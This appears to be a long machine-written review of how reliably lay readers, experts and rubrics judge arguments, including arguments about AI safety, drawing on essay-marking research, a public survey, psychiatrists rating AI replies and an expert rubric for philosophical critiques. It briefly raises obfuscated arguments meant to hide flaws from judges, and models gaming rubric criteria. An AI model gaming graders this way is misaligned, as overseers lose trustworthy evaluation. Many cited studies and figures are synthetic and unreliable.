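*The assessment of writing ability* (1997) found that lay readers were reliable on the content of students' writing, and that experts had an advantage mainly in judging language. This doesn't show that non-experts can judge the content of arguments about AI safety. The lay readers in essay studies mostly lack experience of teaching and marking, but they still understand the text. A chemistry student, for example, can understand everything in a 16-year-old's English essay. A lay reader of an argument about AI control may not know that a premise is false, or that researchers answered an objection years ago. Two such readers can agree perfectly because neither noticed the mistake.

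Rating arguments on separate dimensions could help show where non-experts' ratings are unreliable. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely used scheme, which has three main dimensions. Cogency is whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Effectiveness is how well the argument persuades an audience, through clarity, tone, order, credibility and emotional appeal. Reasonableness is whether the argument helps to resolve the dispute, including by answering counterarguments. A lay reader can judge whether an argument is clear, but often needs knowledge of the subject to judge whether its premises are acceptable.

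Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, collected ratings of 320 arguments on 15 dimensions from experts, novices and language models. Researchers can use these ratings to compare experts and novices on each dimension and to check whether the members of each group agree with one another. A single overall score might hide a difference between experts and novices on the dimensions that require knowledge. The models are several generations old, so their ratings are mainly of historical interest.

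Few datasets can be used to compare judges by expertise or training. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets of argument quality and found that 45 gave no personal or professional details about the raters. Researchers often chose students or whoever was available. In three datasets, they excluded raters who disagreed with the others, which makes agreement look higher than it was.

### Showing the public arguments about AI risk

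*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a survey by the research group AI Impacts, tested how lay people respond to arguments about AI. About 570 Americans took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven arguments, commented on it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

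One of the eleven arguments was a control. The same introduction presented all eleven as arguments that AI might threaten humanity, but the control argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It had the third-highest average rating, though all eleven averages were between 2 and 3, and it ranked third from last at raising people's estimates of the danger. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise.

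The ranking itself means little. If participants were divided evenly among the arguments, about 45 people rated each one. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.2, which is plausible for a five-point scale, two averages would need to differ by about half a point before chance became an unlikely explanation, and all eleven averages lay within one point. "Compelling" is also ambiguous. Someone might reasonably find it compelling that AI will change music without noticing or caring that this doesn't threaten humanity. Still, it is discouraging that the real arguments did not score clearly higher than an irrelevant one.

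In the main round, 65% of people gave the same probability again, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. If the arguments had no overall effect, a gap that large would appear about 6% of the time. The average increase, excluding the control, was about 1.3%. Individual answers were often hard to interpret. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their probability of disaster from 26% to 0%.

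In the first round, when AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. In later rounds, without the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. A split of 21 to 7 would rarely occur by chance, but comparing different rounds gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning people within one round. Lowering an estimate after reading a good counterargument is also reasonable. Even without a counterargument, an argument can reassure a reader who had expected a stronger one.

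The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. A commenter on the post noticed that it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while participants' starting estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. The experts' figure therefore gave many participants a reason to worry less.

The answer format also affected people's estimates. People who used a slider changed their estimates more, both up and down, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who chose from buttons started with substantially lower estimates. AI Impacts suspects that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Such format effects are unrelated to the arguments and could easily be larger than the 1.3% effect the arguments produced.

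AI Impacts calls the survey small and scrappy, and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking. No participant rated more than one argument, so they had nothing to compare it with, and differences in how harshly they used the scale added noise to the ratings. The survey also had no expert ratings to compare with theirs. It is good evidence that a change of opinion is a poor measure of an argument's quality, but much weaker evidence that lay people couldn't rank the arguments if someone showed them several and explained what to look for.

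### Three psychiatrists with a rubric

Experts who have a rubric and practise using it can also disagree badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from AI models to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

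The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor, and values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that might support suicidal thoughts than about replies that might punish behaviour related to attention deficit disorder, although a wrong judgment about suicide could do far more harm.

Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", which covered how clearly the reply explained the limits of an AI model. Psychiatrists A and C understood the rubric but disagreed about what an AI ought to say. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a reply deserved a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies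 that A gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement arose this way, with each psychiatrist applying a coherent clinical philosophy, but the evidence is thinner for the other factors. Each psychiatrist rated every reply only once, so their individual consistency is unknown. The description of C as the strictest rater also depends on which way a scale runs. Jafari and colleagues say that 5 was the best score on every factor, which would mean that C's average of 4.73 for severity of harm was a sign of seeing the least danger, but they interpret it as a sign of seeing the most. The replies may also have been fairly similar in quality, which lowers an intraclass correlation even when the judges are careful.

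### Does a concrete task make up for expertise?

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found much higher agreement than the psychiatrists' among people without clinical or other professional credentials in the subject. They recruited 50 "specialised AI participants" through Prolific, the online platform where Petrova and Burden work. The participants read conversations in which an AI model was under pressure to behave badly, and scored its behaviour from 1 to 5, with a list of good and bad behaviours for each conversation. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims expert credentials, and the model should stick to its criticism. Five people rated each of 50 conversations, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73, compared with 0.147 for the psychiatrists over all factors.

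The conversations differed too much from the psychiatrists' material to show that a concrete task matters more than expertise. Petrova and Burden deliberately included 12 clear passes and 8 clear failures along with 30 borderline cases, and clear cases raise alpha. On borderline conversations, the five scores had a standard deviation of 1.01, or a variance of about 1.02. If alpha uses squared distances, it equals 1 minus this variance divided by the variance of all the ratings. To reach 0.73 on the borderline cases alone, the variance of all the ratings would have to be about 3.8. The highest possible variance on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4, when half the scores are 1 and half are 5, so agreement on the borderline cases must have been far lower than 0.73. If the variance of all the ratings were a more ordinary 1.5, alpha would be 0.32.

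*Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* (Bramley, 2009) summarises the general finding that examiners agree more on structured questions than on essays, and more when the mark scheme leaves less to their judgment. Eckes cites an analysis in which differences between raters accounted for as much as 49% of the variance in ratings when raters had to infer a quality they couldn't observe directly, such as a personality trait.

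Concrete criteria can't always replace expertise, though. Royal-Dawson and Baird's graduates did about as well as the teachers on a long, open-ended writing task, but not on the Shakespeare tasks, where knowing the course helped. The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries", even though it looked like one of the more concrete factors on their list. A stricter rubric could have required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and the psychiatrists would probably have agreed on whether each reply contained one. But then whoever wrote the rubric would have settled the dispute between A and C, possibly without knowing it existed. Writing such criteria for an argument about AI safety also requires someone who already knows which mistakes to look for.

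### What judges use when they can't assess the substance

A judge who can't tell whether an argument is sound can still see how long it is, how well the author writes, how confident the author sounds and whether the conclusion is agreeable. These cues have some value, and longer student essays, for instance, tend to be better. In Attali's study, experienced raters' scores followed essay length more closely than newly trained raters' scores did, so reliance on length isn't limited to beginners. But length is a much poorer guide to the quality of a language model's argument, because a model can fill another page without the work it takes a student.

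Clean prose can affect what readers think of the author. In *Modeling student evaluations of writing and authors*, college students rated four essays that contained no errors, lower-level errors, higher-level errors or both kinds. Their ratings of the writing and of the author's intelligence and knowledge correlated so closely that a statistical analysis combined them into one factor. Experts form overall impressions too. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of a harm correlated at 0.914, even though a severe harm can be very unlikely.

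Confidence has a similar effect. In 2004 the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, along with what had happened to the stocks. One adviser gave moderate probabilities that matched the outcomes well, and the other gave more extreme, overconfident ones. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and thought that adviser knew more.

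The influence of prior belief is easiest to see in formal logic, where answers can be checked. In experiments published in 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to say only whether a conclusion followed from its premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, and therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises.

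| Share of people who accepted the argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, but the gap was 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable and only 18 when it was believable. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found a similar bias in how people judge evidence. They gave 48 students, half for and half against the death penalty, the same two studies with opposite results, and each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Judges of AI safety arguments often have strong opinions about AI risk before they start reading. If they behave like these participants, they will be most likely to accept a bad argument when they already agree with its conclusion.

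### When disagreement is worth keeping

Jafari and colleagues object to treating disagreement as error, as the discussion has so far. They argue that disagreement between experts on a question like boundaries is informative, and that averaging their ratings destroys that information. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard. C also gave almost every reply the same score, so the ranking of the replies by average score depends almost entirely on the other two psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, keeping their ratings separate, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for a closer human review.

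Romberg and colleagues make the same case for arguments, holding that several assessments of an argument can be valid at once. This is most convincing for persuasive power, since an argument may persuade engineers but not lawyers, and both groups would be right about its effect on them. They also worry that using majority labels excludes minority views. Only 24 of the 103 datasets they reviewed include the individual ratings, so for most of the others nobody can check what disagreement was lost when the ratings were combined.

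But a lot of disagreement is just error, as Romberg and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the disagreement over critiques disappeared when Emery Cooper double-checked the ratings, and this probably didn't suppress anyone's perspective. The researchers who disagreed about whether a proposal was foundational or unoriginal are a better example of a difference in values, because they kept their rankings after hearing each other's reasons. Diederich and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement in 1961. Their schools of thought were systematic, but random error and personal quirks together made up more than half of the variation. They couldn't separate the error from the quirks because each reader graded each paper only once. Having the same judges rate some texts again, without seeing their earlier scores, would help.

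Whether to preserve a disagreement between judges or average it away also depends on the decision. A funder can back several proposals, one favored by each school of thought. A company deciding whether a safety case justifies releasing a model has to act on one answer. If one judge in five has found a fatal flaw, the average score will make the case look only slightly worse, so the company should read that judge's reasons before averaging the scores.

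## Rubrics, and what one did for arguments about AI and philosophy

A rubric is meant to get judges to look for the same things and use the scale in the same way. The psychiatrists' experience shows that this can fail even after practice. Universities have used rubrics for decades, and researchers have published several reviews of how well they work. Much less evidence exists on rubrics for arguments about AI, and most of it comes from one that Cooper and colleagues wrote for their collection of critiques.

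### Kinds of rubric

With a holistic rubric, a judge considers everything at once and gives one score. With an analytic rubric, the judge scores several criteria separately, such as an essay's evidence and structure, and a formula usually combines the scores. *Appropriate Criteria* (Brookhart, 2018), a review of 46 studies from higher education, notes that a holistic score takes less time and effort, while separate scores give students better feedback. A guide by HEQCO (2020), an Ontario agency that studies higher education, describes analytic rubrics as often more accurate for individual students and holistic ones as easier and cheaper for large-scale tests. Separate scores also make it easier to see why judges disagree, or whether they really agree. If two judges both give an argument 3 out of 5, one may think that its premises are false and the other that its point is true but minor.

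Each score also needs an anchor, which is a description of the work that deserves it. Brookhart quotes one from a rubric for research theses that requires the questions, design, results and inferences to form a consistent argument. Another, from a rubric for speeches, describes the speaker's delivery as "average". Judges with different standards could follow that anchor and give the same speech different scores.

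Exemplars are sample texts with scores that experts have agreed on. A judge can score a new text by comparing it with the exemplars, which helps when good work is easier to recognise than to describe. Brookhart cites the education researcher D. Royce Sadler, who argued in 2014 that written criteria cannot mean the same thing in every context, and that people should infer the standard from a body of examples instead. Training usually combines the rubric with exemplars. Markers score some sample texts, compare their scores with the agreed ones and discuss the differences.

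### What the reviews found

In 2007 Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by exemplars or training, but do not by themselves make judgments valid. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, likewise found that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work fairly similarly, and called for more attention to validity and reliability.

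Later reviews couldn't confirm that any particular design works best. Brookhart found no relationship between the type of rubric and its reliability or validity. However, 29 of the 51 rubrics in the review were analytic with proper descriptions, and only four were holistic with proper descriptions. Nearly all the studies also reported good results, perhaps because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. With so few holistic rubrics and so little variation in results, the review could easily have missed a real difference.

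Ellison (2026), in *A systematic review of rubric types*, had similar trouble reviewing 63 studies. Only 39 described their rubrics in enough detail to classify them. Of those, 29 used no exemplars and just two used holistic scoring. The studies that reported more consistent marking had no design feature in common, and much of their evidence was staff and student opinion. That is weaker evidence than measured agreement, since markers can think they are consistent while giving quite different scores.

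The rubric's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of training. Markers usually learn to use a rubric during training, so comparing trained and untrained markers measures their combined effect. There is decent evidence for using a rubric, exemplars and training together, but much less for using a rubric alone.

A bigger worry is that people who write rubrics tend to include whatever they can easily describe. Brookhart's example is the criterion "has three sources". Two markers will agree almost perfectly on the count, but it doesn't show whether the sources are relevant or credible. Ellison points out that analytic rubrics depend on their designers being able to describe every way work can succeed or fail. Critics also complain of "criteria compliance", which the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* describes as students aiming only to meet the bar.

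Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 27 publications critical of rubrics and found that, with a few exceptions, the evidence behind the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. This finding is more reassuring for classrooms, where teachers often use rubrics to help students learn, than for training an AI model on a judge's scores. A model rewarded for citing three sources will learn to cite three sources, whether or not they improve the argument.

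### A rubric for critiques

Cooper and colleagues tried to write a rubric for how much an objection damages a position, which is much harder to specify. Their dataset is called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). The paper's text, dated September 2025, describes 951 critiques of 442 positions. The version they announced in August 2026 has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. The figures below on how closely people agreed come from the paper's smaller dataset.

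Raters score every critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a reader can work out its meaning, after some effort |
| Dead weight | How much of the text neither makes an argument nor clarifies one |
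| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength have a numerical meaning. Suppose that a reader fully believes a position. A centrality of 0.5 means that refuting the claims under attack would halve this belief. A strength of 0.5 means that the critique halves the reader's belief in those claims. The two combine by multiplication:

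belief after reading the critique = 1 − (strength × centrality)

If the product is 0.25, the critique refutes a quarter of the position.

An example from the rubric shows one way to calculate a centrality score. Someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough to make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. If X is false, the chance of Z drops to 50%, which is a third lower, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. Now suppose a critique of X has a strength of 0.6 and cuts the chance of X from 50% to 20%. The chance of Z falls to 1 − (0.8 × 0.5), or 60%. This is a fifth lower than 75%, which matches the critique's strength multiplied by its centrality (0.6 × 1/3).

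Multiplying centrality by strength also means that adding a bad objection to a good one doesn't lower the product. A critique that completely refutes X and attacks nothing else has a centrality of 1/3 and a strength of 1. If its author adds a hopeless attack on Y, the critique targets everything that supports Z, so its centrality rises to 1. Raters lower its strength to 1/3, and the product stays the same. The failed attack can still lower the correctness score.

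Many of the instructions settle questions on which careful readers could differ. Raters read the position fairly literally, and if it is ambiguous they give extra weight to the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. They give no credit for appeals to authority, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" has a strength of 0 as an objection to an argument for dualism. They also ignore whether they had already thought of the objection. They usually lower the strength if a small change to the position would avoid the objection, except for proposed methods and experiments. A critique that finds a loophole in an AI alignment technique should still score highly, even if the loophole is easy to close. These choices are sensible, but another group could choose differently, so some of the agreement that a rubric produces comes only from raters following the same conventions.

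Clarity depends on whether a reader who makes the effort can find out exactly what a text means, not on how easy it is to read, so a dense but rigorous proof would generally get a 1. Cooper and colleagues included this dimension partly because of obfuscated arguments, which are so convoluted that a judge cannot locate the flaw. Dead weight covers sentences such as "the position doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue", unless the author then names the complexities. A bad argument does not count as dead weight, because it at least tries to make a point.

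For the overall score, raters start by multiplying strength by centrality, then adjust. Good writing raises the score, but far less than a successful objection does. For example, insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if it is buried in errors and waffle.

### A true objection to the wrong claim

The rubric's AI example is a critique of the claim that a perfect memory makes AI agents "potentially" very dangerous. The critique describes a harmless agent of this kind. If the description is convincing, it refutes the claim that these agents are *necessarily* dangerous, so the critique's strength is reasonably high. But the position is only that they are potentially dangerous, so the critique's centrality is very low.

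Cooper and colleagues give no exact scores for this example. If the critique's strength were 0.8 and its centrality 0.05, their product would be 0.04, and someone who fully believed the position should still be 96% confident in it. Every other specific score could be perfect, because the critique is true, clear and focused, with nothing superfluous. A rubric that averaged the six specific scores, with dead weight reversed, would then give it 0.81. Such simple combinations are common in education, and Ellison found unweighted analytic scoring in 24 of the 39 rubrics. A non-expert who checked the critique for truth, clarity and focus would approve of it and miss its low centrality.

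Another example requires a finer distinction. The position is an argument meant to derive a moral "ought" from facts alone: one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and anyone can accept it without accepting an obligation. A different critique is aimed at the second premise, because accepting that all her beliefs are true means endorsing whatever moral claims she believes.

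Three expert raters agreed almost completely, giving the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 and the correct one 0.95, 1 and 1. The model Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken one 0.9. The two critiques open with the same sentence, so a judge who went by tone would struggle to tell them apart. The argument is short enough for a reader to check that the experts were right.

### Why only the product counts

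Raters often agree about how much damage a critique does but disagree about how much of that damage to attribute to the critique's strength and how much to its centrality. One position in the dataset is that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because voters can express their preferences honestly without thinking strategically. A critique of this position gives the example of a voter, Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Her most honest vote would be for both A and B, but if she is confident that C will lose and fears that B might beat A, she should vote for A alone, so she has to think strategically. Four of the experts rated this critique.

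| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The strength scores range from 0.55 to 0.94, but this may overstate the disagreement, because strength depends on which claim the critique is taken to target. The critique almost completely refutes the narrow claim that approval voters needn't be strategic, which is a fairly minor part of the position. It is less successful against the broader and more important claim that approval voting lets people express themselves well. Finnveden's scores fit the narrow reading better than Emery Cooper's do. Their scores differ by 0.27 on strength but only about 0.02 on the product.

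Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so often that they don't try to resolve disagreements about strength or centrality separately, and they don't score models on either one alone. They kept both dimensions because scoring them separately helped raters think about a critique and understand one another's scores.

The products look closer together than the strength ratings because they span 0.13 rather than 0.39, but multiplying by a number below 1 shrinks every gap. The highest product is still 1.6 times the lowest, close to the ratio of 1.7 for strength. Emery Cooper and Oesterheld gave nearly the same strength but different centralities, so their products differ because they disagreed about how much the objection matters. Using the product can't remove that disagreement, though it does remove disagreement about how to split a judgment between strength and centrality.

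### The rating test

Cooper and colleagues measured agreement most carefully on 52 critiques of 19 positions, which they discussed for seven to eight hours over two meetings. The four main raters (Emery Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner) scored all 52, Lukas Gloor scored 43 and Finnveden 23. At first, no rater saw the others' scores. The raters spent additional time writing about the critiques and revising their scores. Their instructions were to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not simply because others disagreed.

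This took a lot of time. The six-person meetings alone took about 50 person-minutes per critique. Each rating of a short text takes another 5 to 15 minutes, and some critiques take more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the announcement of an early release.

The measure of disagreement is a weighted average of the absolute differences between two sets of scores. The overall score has a weight of 0.5, strength × centrality 0.2, clarity and correctness 0.1 each, and dead weight and single issue 0.05 each. If a critique's clarity score is below 0.5, only clarity and the overall score count, because the other scores would mean little. The table gives the distance from the average of everyone's final ratings.

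| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Emery Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
| Emery Cooper, after double-checking most of them | 0.077 |

Emery Cooper double-checked before any discussion, and this achieved most of what the discussion did for the group. Cooper felt that the model judges' ratings helped little at that stage compared with checking again. These distances differ slightly from those used for the agreement ceiling because the measure is not quite symmetric.

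The distances after discussion slightly understate the raters' disagreement, because the average includes each rater's own scores. A rater's distance from the average of the others is a third larger than the distance from the full average when there are four raters, and a fifth larger when there are six. Correcting for this would put the final distances at roughly 0.07 to 0.09, which is still small.

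Even before discussion, the raters mostly agreed on which critiques of a position were better. On Cooper and colleagues' weighted count of ranking mistakes, the initial ratings had an average error of 0.007 to 0.024, compared with 0.173 for random guessing on the main dataset. The raters' errors and the random-guessing figure come from different sets of critiques, and 52 critiques give an imprecise estimate, but the raters were clearly far better than chance.

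Distances between single raters are larger, as expected when both raters make mistakes. Oesterheld had a distance of 0.139 from Emery Cooper's first ratings on 209 critiques, Nguyen 0.151 on 103, and Kastner 0.159 on 127. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a distance of about 0.21 on the same critiques.

The mix of critiques probably made agreement easier. Those written by AI models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Except in some early ratings, the raters did not see where a critique came from, but they could often tell when a model had written it. If they shared a low opinion of model-written text, they would agree more without rating more accurately.

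### Why some disagreements remained

Discussion reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to a difference of at most 0.3 between any two raters, but three stayed large. In one of them, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

Another concerned an intuition about freedom. The position was that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compared a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth. It argued that it would be strange to call the first person free to walk and the second unfree, since both live with the same constraint. Emery Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three main raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. A reader who already thinks of freedom as the absence of interference may not find that distinction strange, so the rating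 partly depends on whether the rater accepts the conclusion.

The last large disagreement was about whether the position's author had already considered the critique's objection. The position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, and should relocate households, with compensation, if quotas fail. The critique objected that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Anyone who proposes forced relocation has presumably thought of this, so the objection should have little effect. But the position never mentions such a right, so the critique could also be read as pointing out a serious omission. Oesterheld gave the critique 0.13, Nguyen 0.40, Emery Cooper 0.45 and Kastner 0.70.

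Across the dataset, Cooper and colleagues found that interpretation was perhaps the biggest source of disagreements that were hard to resolve. One of the positions is a blog post by Oesterheld, and the raters debated what its conclusion was even though Oesterheld was one of them. When a critique is vague, a rater who knows a good objection in the area may read it into the text. Expertise can make this worse, since experts know more good objections. The raters also disagreed about how much credit to give when a model's critique seems to make a correct point by accident, which sometimes happens, and the next sentence shows a misunderstanding of it.

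Ratings also depend on how much background knowledge is assumed. One position holds that selecting for a deaf child during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique of it appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Selection isn't worse for the deaf child, who would otherwise not have existed. Many people find such views intuitive, so the critique seems fairly strong at first, but it seems weaker to a rater who knows the standard objections to them. The rubric did not specify whether to assume that knowledge, and the raters tried to strike a balance. A lay reader who doesn't know the objections would tend to rate the critique more highly while still applying the rubric correctly.

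Other disagreements were less interesting. Large gaps in correctness often arose because a rater had estimated the share of true statements by eye and got it wrong, and the raters usually settled these quickly. Some of the smaller gaps arose because the middle of the strength scale was vague.

### Are arguments easier to judge than conclusions?

The dataset depends on the idea that people can judge arguments less subjectively than conclusions. The rating test offers some direct support for this, because raters who held opposite views about one critique's conclusion still agreed closely about the critique's strength. But this is a single critique, and the test did not measure how much raters disagreed about conclusions in general. A simple way to measure that would be to ask the same people how likely each position is to be true, and check whether their answers vary more than their ratings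 of the critiques.

Sometimes the two can't be separated. If a position explicitly depends on God existing, and a critique simply denies that God exists, raters have to decide how plausible God's existence is. Cooper and colleagues found that such cases caused much less disagreement than interpretation did, although they accept that other raters might have had a different experience. They conclude that rating arguments can reduce subjectivity substantially but not eliminate it. Their evidence makes a reduction plausible, but its size is unknown.

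*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), a newer study of philosophical arguments, found much less agreement. Language models defined everyday concepts, such as "game" and "friend", and invented counterexamples to the definitions. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students then judged whether 60 of the counterexamples were valid. Pairs of judges agreed on 57% to 78% of them, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.10 to 0.38, with an average of about 0.27. Their scores for how important each counterexample was had correlations of 0.23 to 0.52.

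Some of their disagreements resemble those in LMCA. For example, one definition of "accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample, and a fourth thought the definition already covered the case correctly. The fifth found the definition ambiguous, because "wrong" could be part of what the speaker says or a fact about what the other person did.

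The raters in this study used four categories (two kinds of valid counterexample and two kinds of invalid one) but had no rubric as detailed as the LMCA one. The rubric may not explain the difference in results, because the two groups also rated different material and the studies used different statistics. Many counterexamples depend on a bare intuition, such as whether children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game, and intuitions caused trouble for the LMCA raters too. To find out what the rubric adds, someone would have to give it to a random half of a group of raters and have everyone rate the same critiques.

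### Who reached this agreement

The four main LMCA raters wrote the paper together, and by August 2026 they all worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had spent many hours discussing how to rate critiques, and probably learned much of the standard from each other rather than from the written rubric. Emery Cooper supplied most of the ratings, 946 of the 1,458 in the paper's version. In the August 2026 version, which has 2,140 ratings, Cooper and colleagues say that Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so at least 766 critiques, more than half, have no rating from anyone else. Having one main rater keeps the standard consistent, but it also builds any bias of Cooper's into the answer key.

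The agreement figures also concern philosophy more than AI. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* reports that, at the time of the early release, only a small minority of the critiques were about topics such as AI safety and decision theory. The researchers planned to increase that share. There is no separate figure for rater agreement on arguments about AI safety.

Apparently, no published study has also tested whether lay people can reach this level of agreement using the rubric. Later studies have used it mainly with models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for example, gave models a condensed version and had them rate human-written critiques from the dataset. Rated critiques would be useful examples for human trainees, but *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes training a model on the expert ratings, notes that few of the ratings come with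 comments. Trainees therefore often couldn't tell why a critique got a score such as 0.05.

Lay people could probably learn to score clarity, dead weight and single issue, which mostly require careful reading. Centrality is harder because a rater has to work out what the position depends on, and strength can require knowing what specialists would reply. Correctness would also be a problem, because the rubric allows raters to use an uninformed guess for empirical claims that are hard to check. A lay person could follow the instructions exactly and give half credit to a statement that any specialist would know is false.

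## Severity, drift and order effects, and two ways to correct them

Emery Cooper rated almost every critique in LMCA, so if Cooper is a harsh judge, almost all the scores drop by about the same amount and the critiques' order hardly changes. But when several judges divide the texts between them, a text's score depends partly on who read it. Even a single judge can distort the order by becoming harsher or more generous while working through the texts. Examination boards have dealt with both problems for decades. They have measured most of these errors and have two well-developed ways of correcting some of them.

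### Severity, central tendency and halo

Severity is a judge's consistent tendency to score lower or higher than other judges. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) measured it among 88 raters who scored 67,500 short English essays for a Chinese university entrance exam. A computer distributed the essays at random, so every rater should have received equally good ones, but the raters' average scores ranged from 7.7 to 10.2 out of 20.

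Most raters were much closer together than those extremes. Severity accounted for only 1.6% of the variance in scores, while differences between essays accounted for 51.9%. Neither the essay nor the rater's usual severity explained the remaining 46.5%. Correcting for severity would therefore have improved these scores very little on average, though it would have mattered to a student whose essay went to two harsh raters. Severity can be a bigger problem elsewhere. Eckes found that raters of a German language test differed strongly in severity, although each was fairly consistent overall.

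Central tendency means avoiding the ends of the scale. A review by NFER, the National Foundation for Educational Research in England, describes a study in which training seems to have made some experienced examiners more cautious, so that their marks bunched in the middle. Central tendency also reduces a judge's influence on the average score. If one judge spreads a set of arguments from 1 to 5 and another spreads them from 2.5 to 3.5, their average will mostly follow the first judge's ranking, even if the second judge is more accurate.

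Kim's *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* defines the halo effect as a tendency to give more similar ratings across criteria than the text deserves. The effect is hard to measure because good qualities often do go together, and people who write clearly may also argue well. The psychiatrists' nearly matching scores for how severe and how likely a harm was are a clearer sign of it. If a judge has a strong halo effect, seven scores for a critique may contain little more information than one.

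### The influence of the previous text

A contrast effect occurs when a good text makes the next one look worse, or a poor text makes the next one look better. In a 1975 experiment by Hales and Tokar, student teachers gave two average essays significantly lower marks after five good essays than after five poor ones. In later work reviewed by Meadows and Billington, Hughes and colleagues tried to remove the effect by having markers score separate features of the essay, warning them about the effect, having them sort the essays into categories first, and giving them model essays, but none of these worked. Spear found that two preceding pieces of work were enough to produce a contrast effect, even with science reports, which she had expected teachers to mark more objectively.

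In large examinations, researchers have often found the opposite, an assimilation effect, which pulls scores towards the previous ones. In the Chinese exam, an essay's expected score was 1.8 points higher, or 40% of a standard deviation, if all nine essays before it had scored high than if none had. Such runs were very rare. A more ordinary difference, four high scores among the previous nine rather than one, raised the expected score by about 0.6 points. The effect of a full run of nine ranged from almost nothing to 4.5 points across raters, and the effect was weaker among more experienced raters.

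The two results may differ because the tasks differed. The experimenters mostly had untrained markers read a few essays that differed obviously in quality, whereas examination raters read many similar essays under time pressure. Attali found in 2011 that assimilation was weaker when more time passed between ratings, which fits this explanation. But some of the apparent assimilation could be short-term drift. If a rater is generous all afternoon, high scores will follow high scores even if no essay affects the score of the next.

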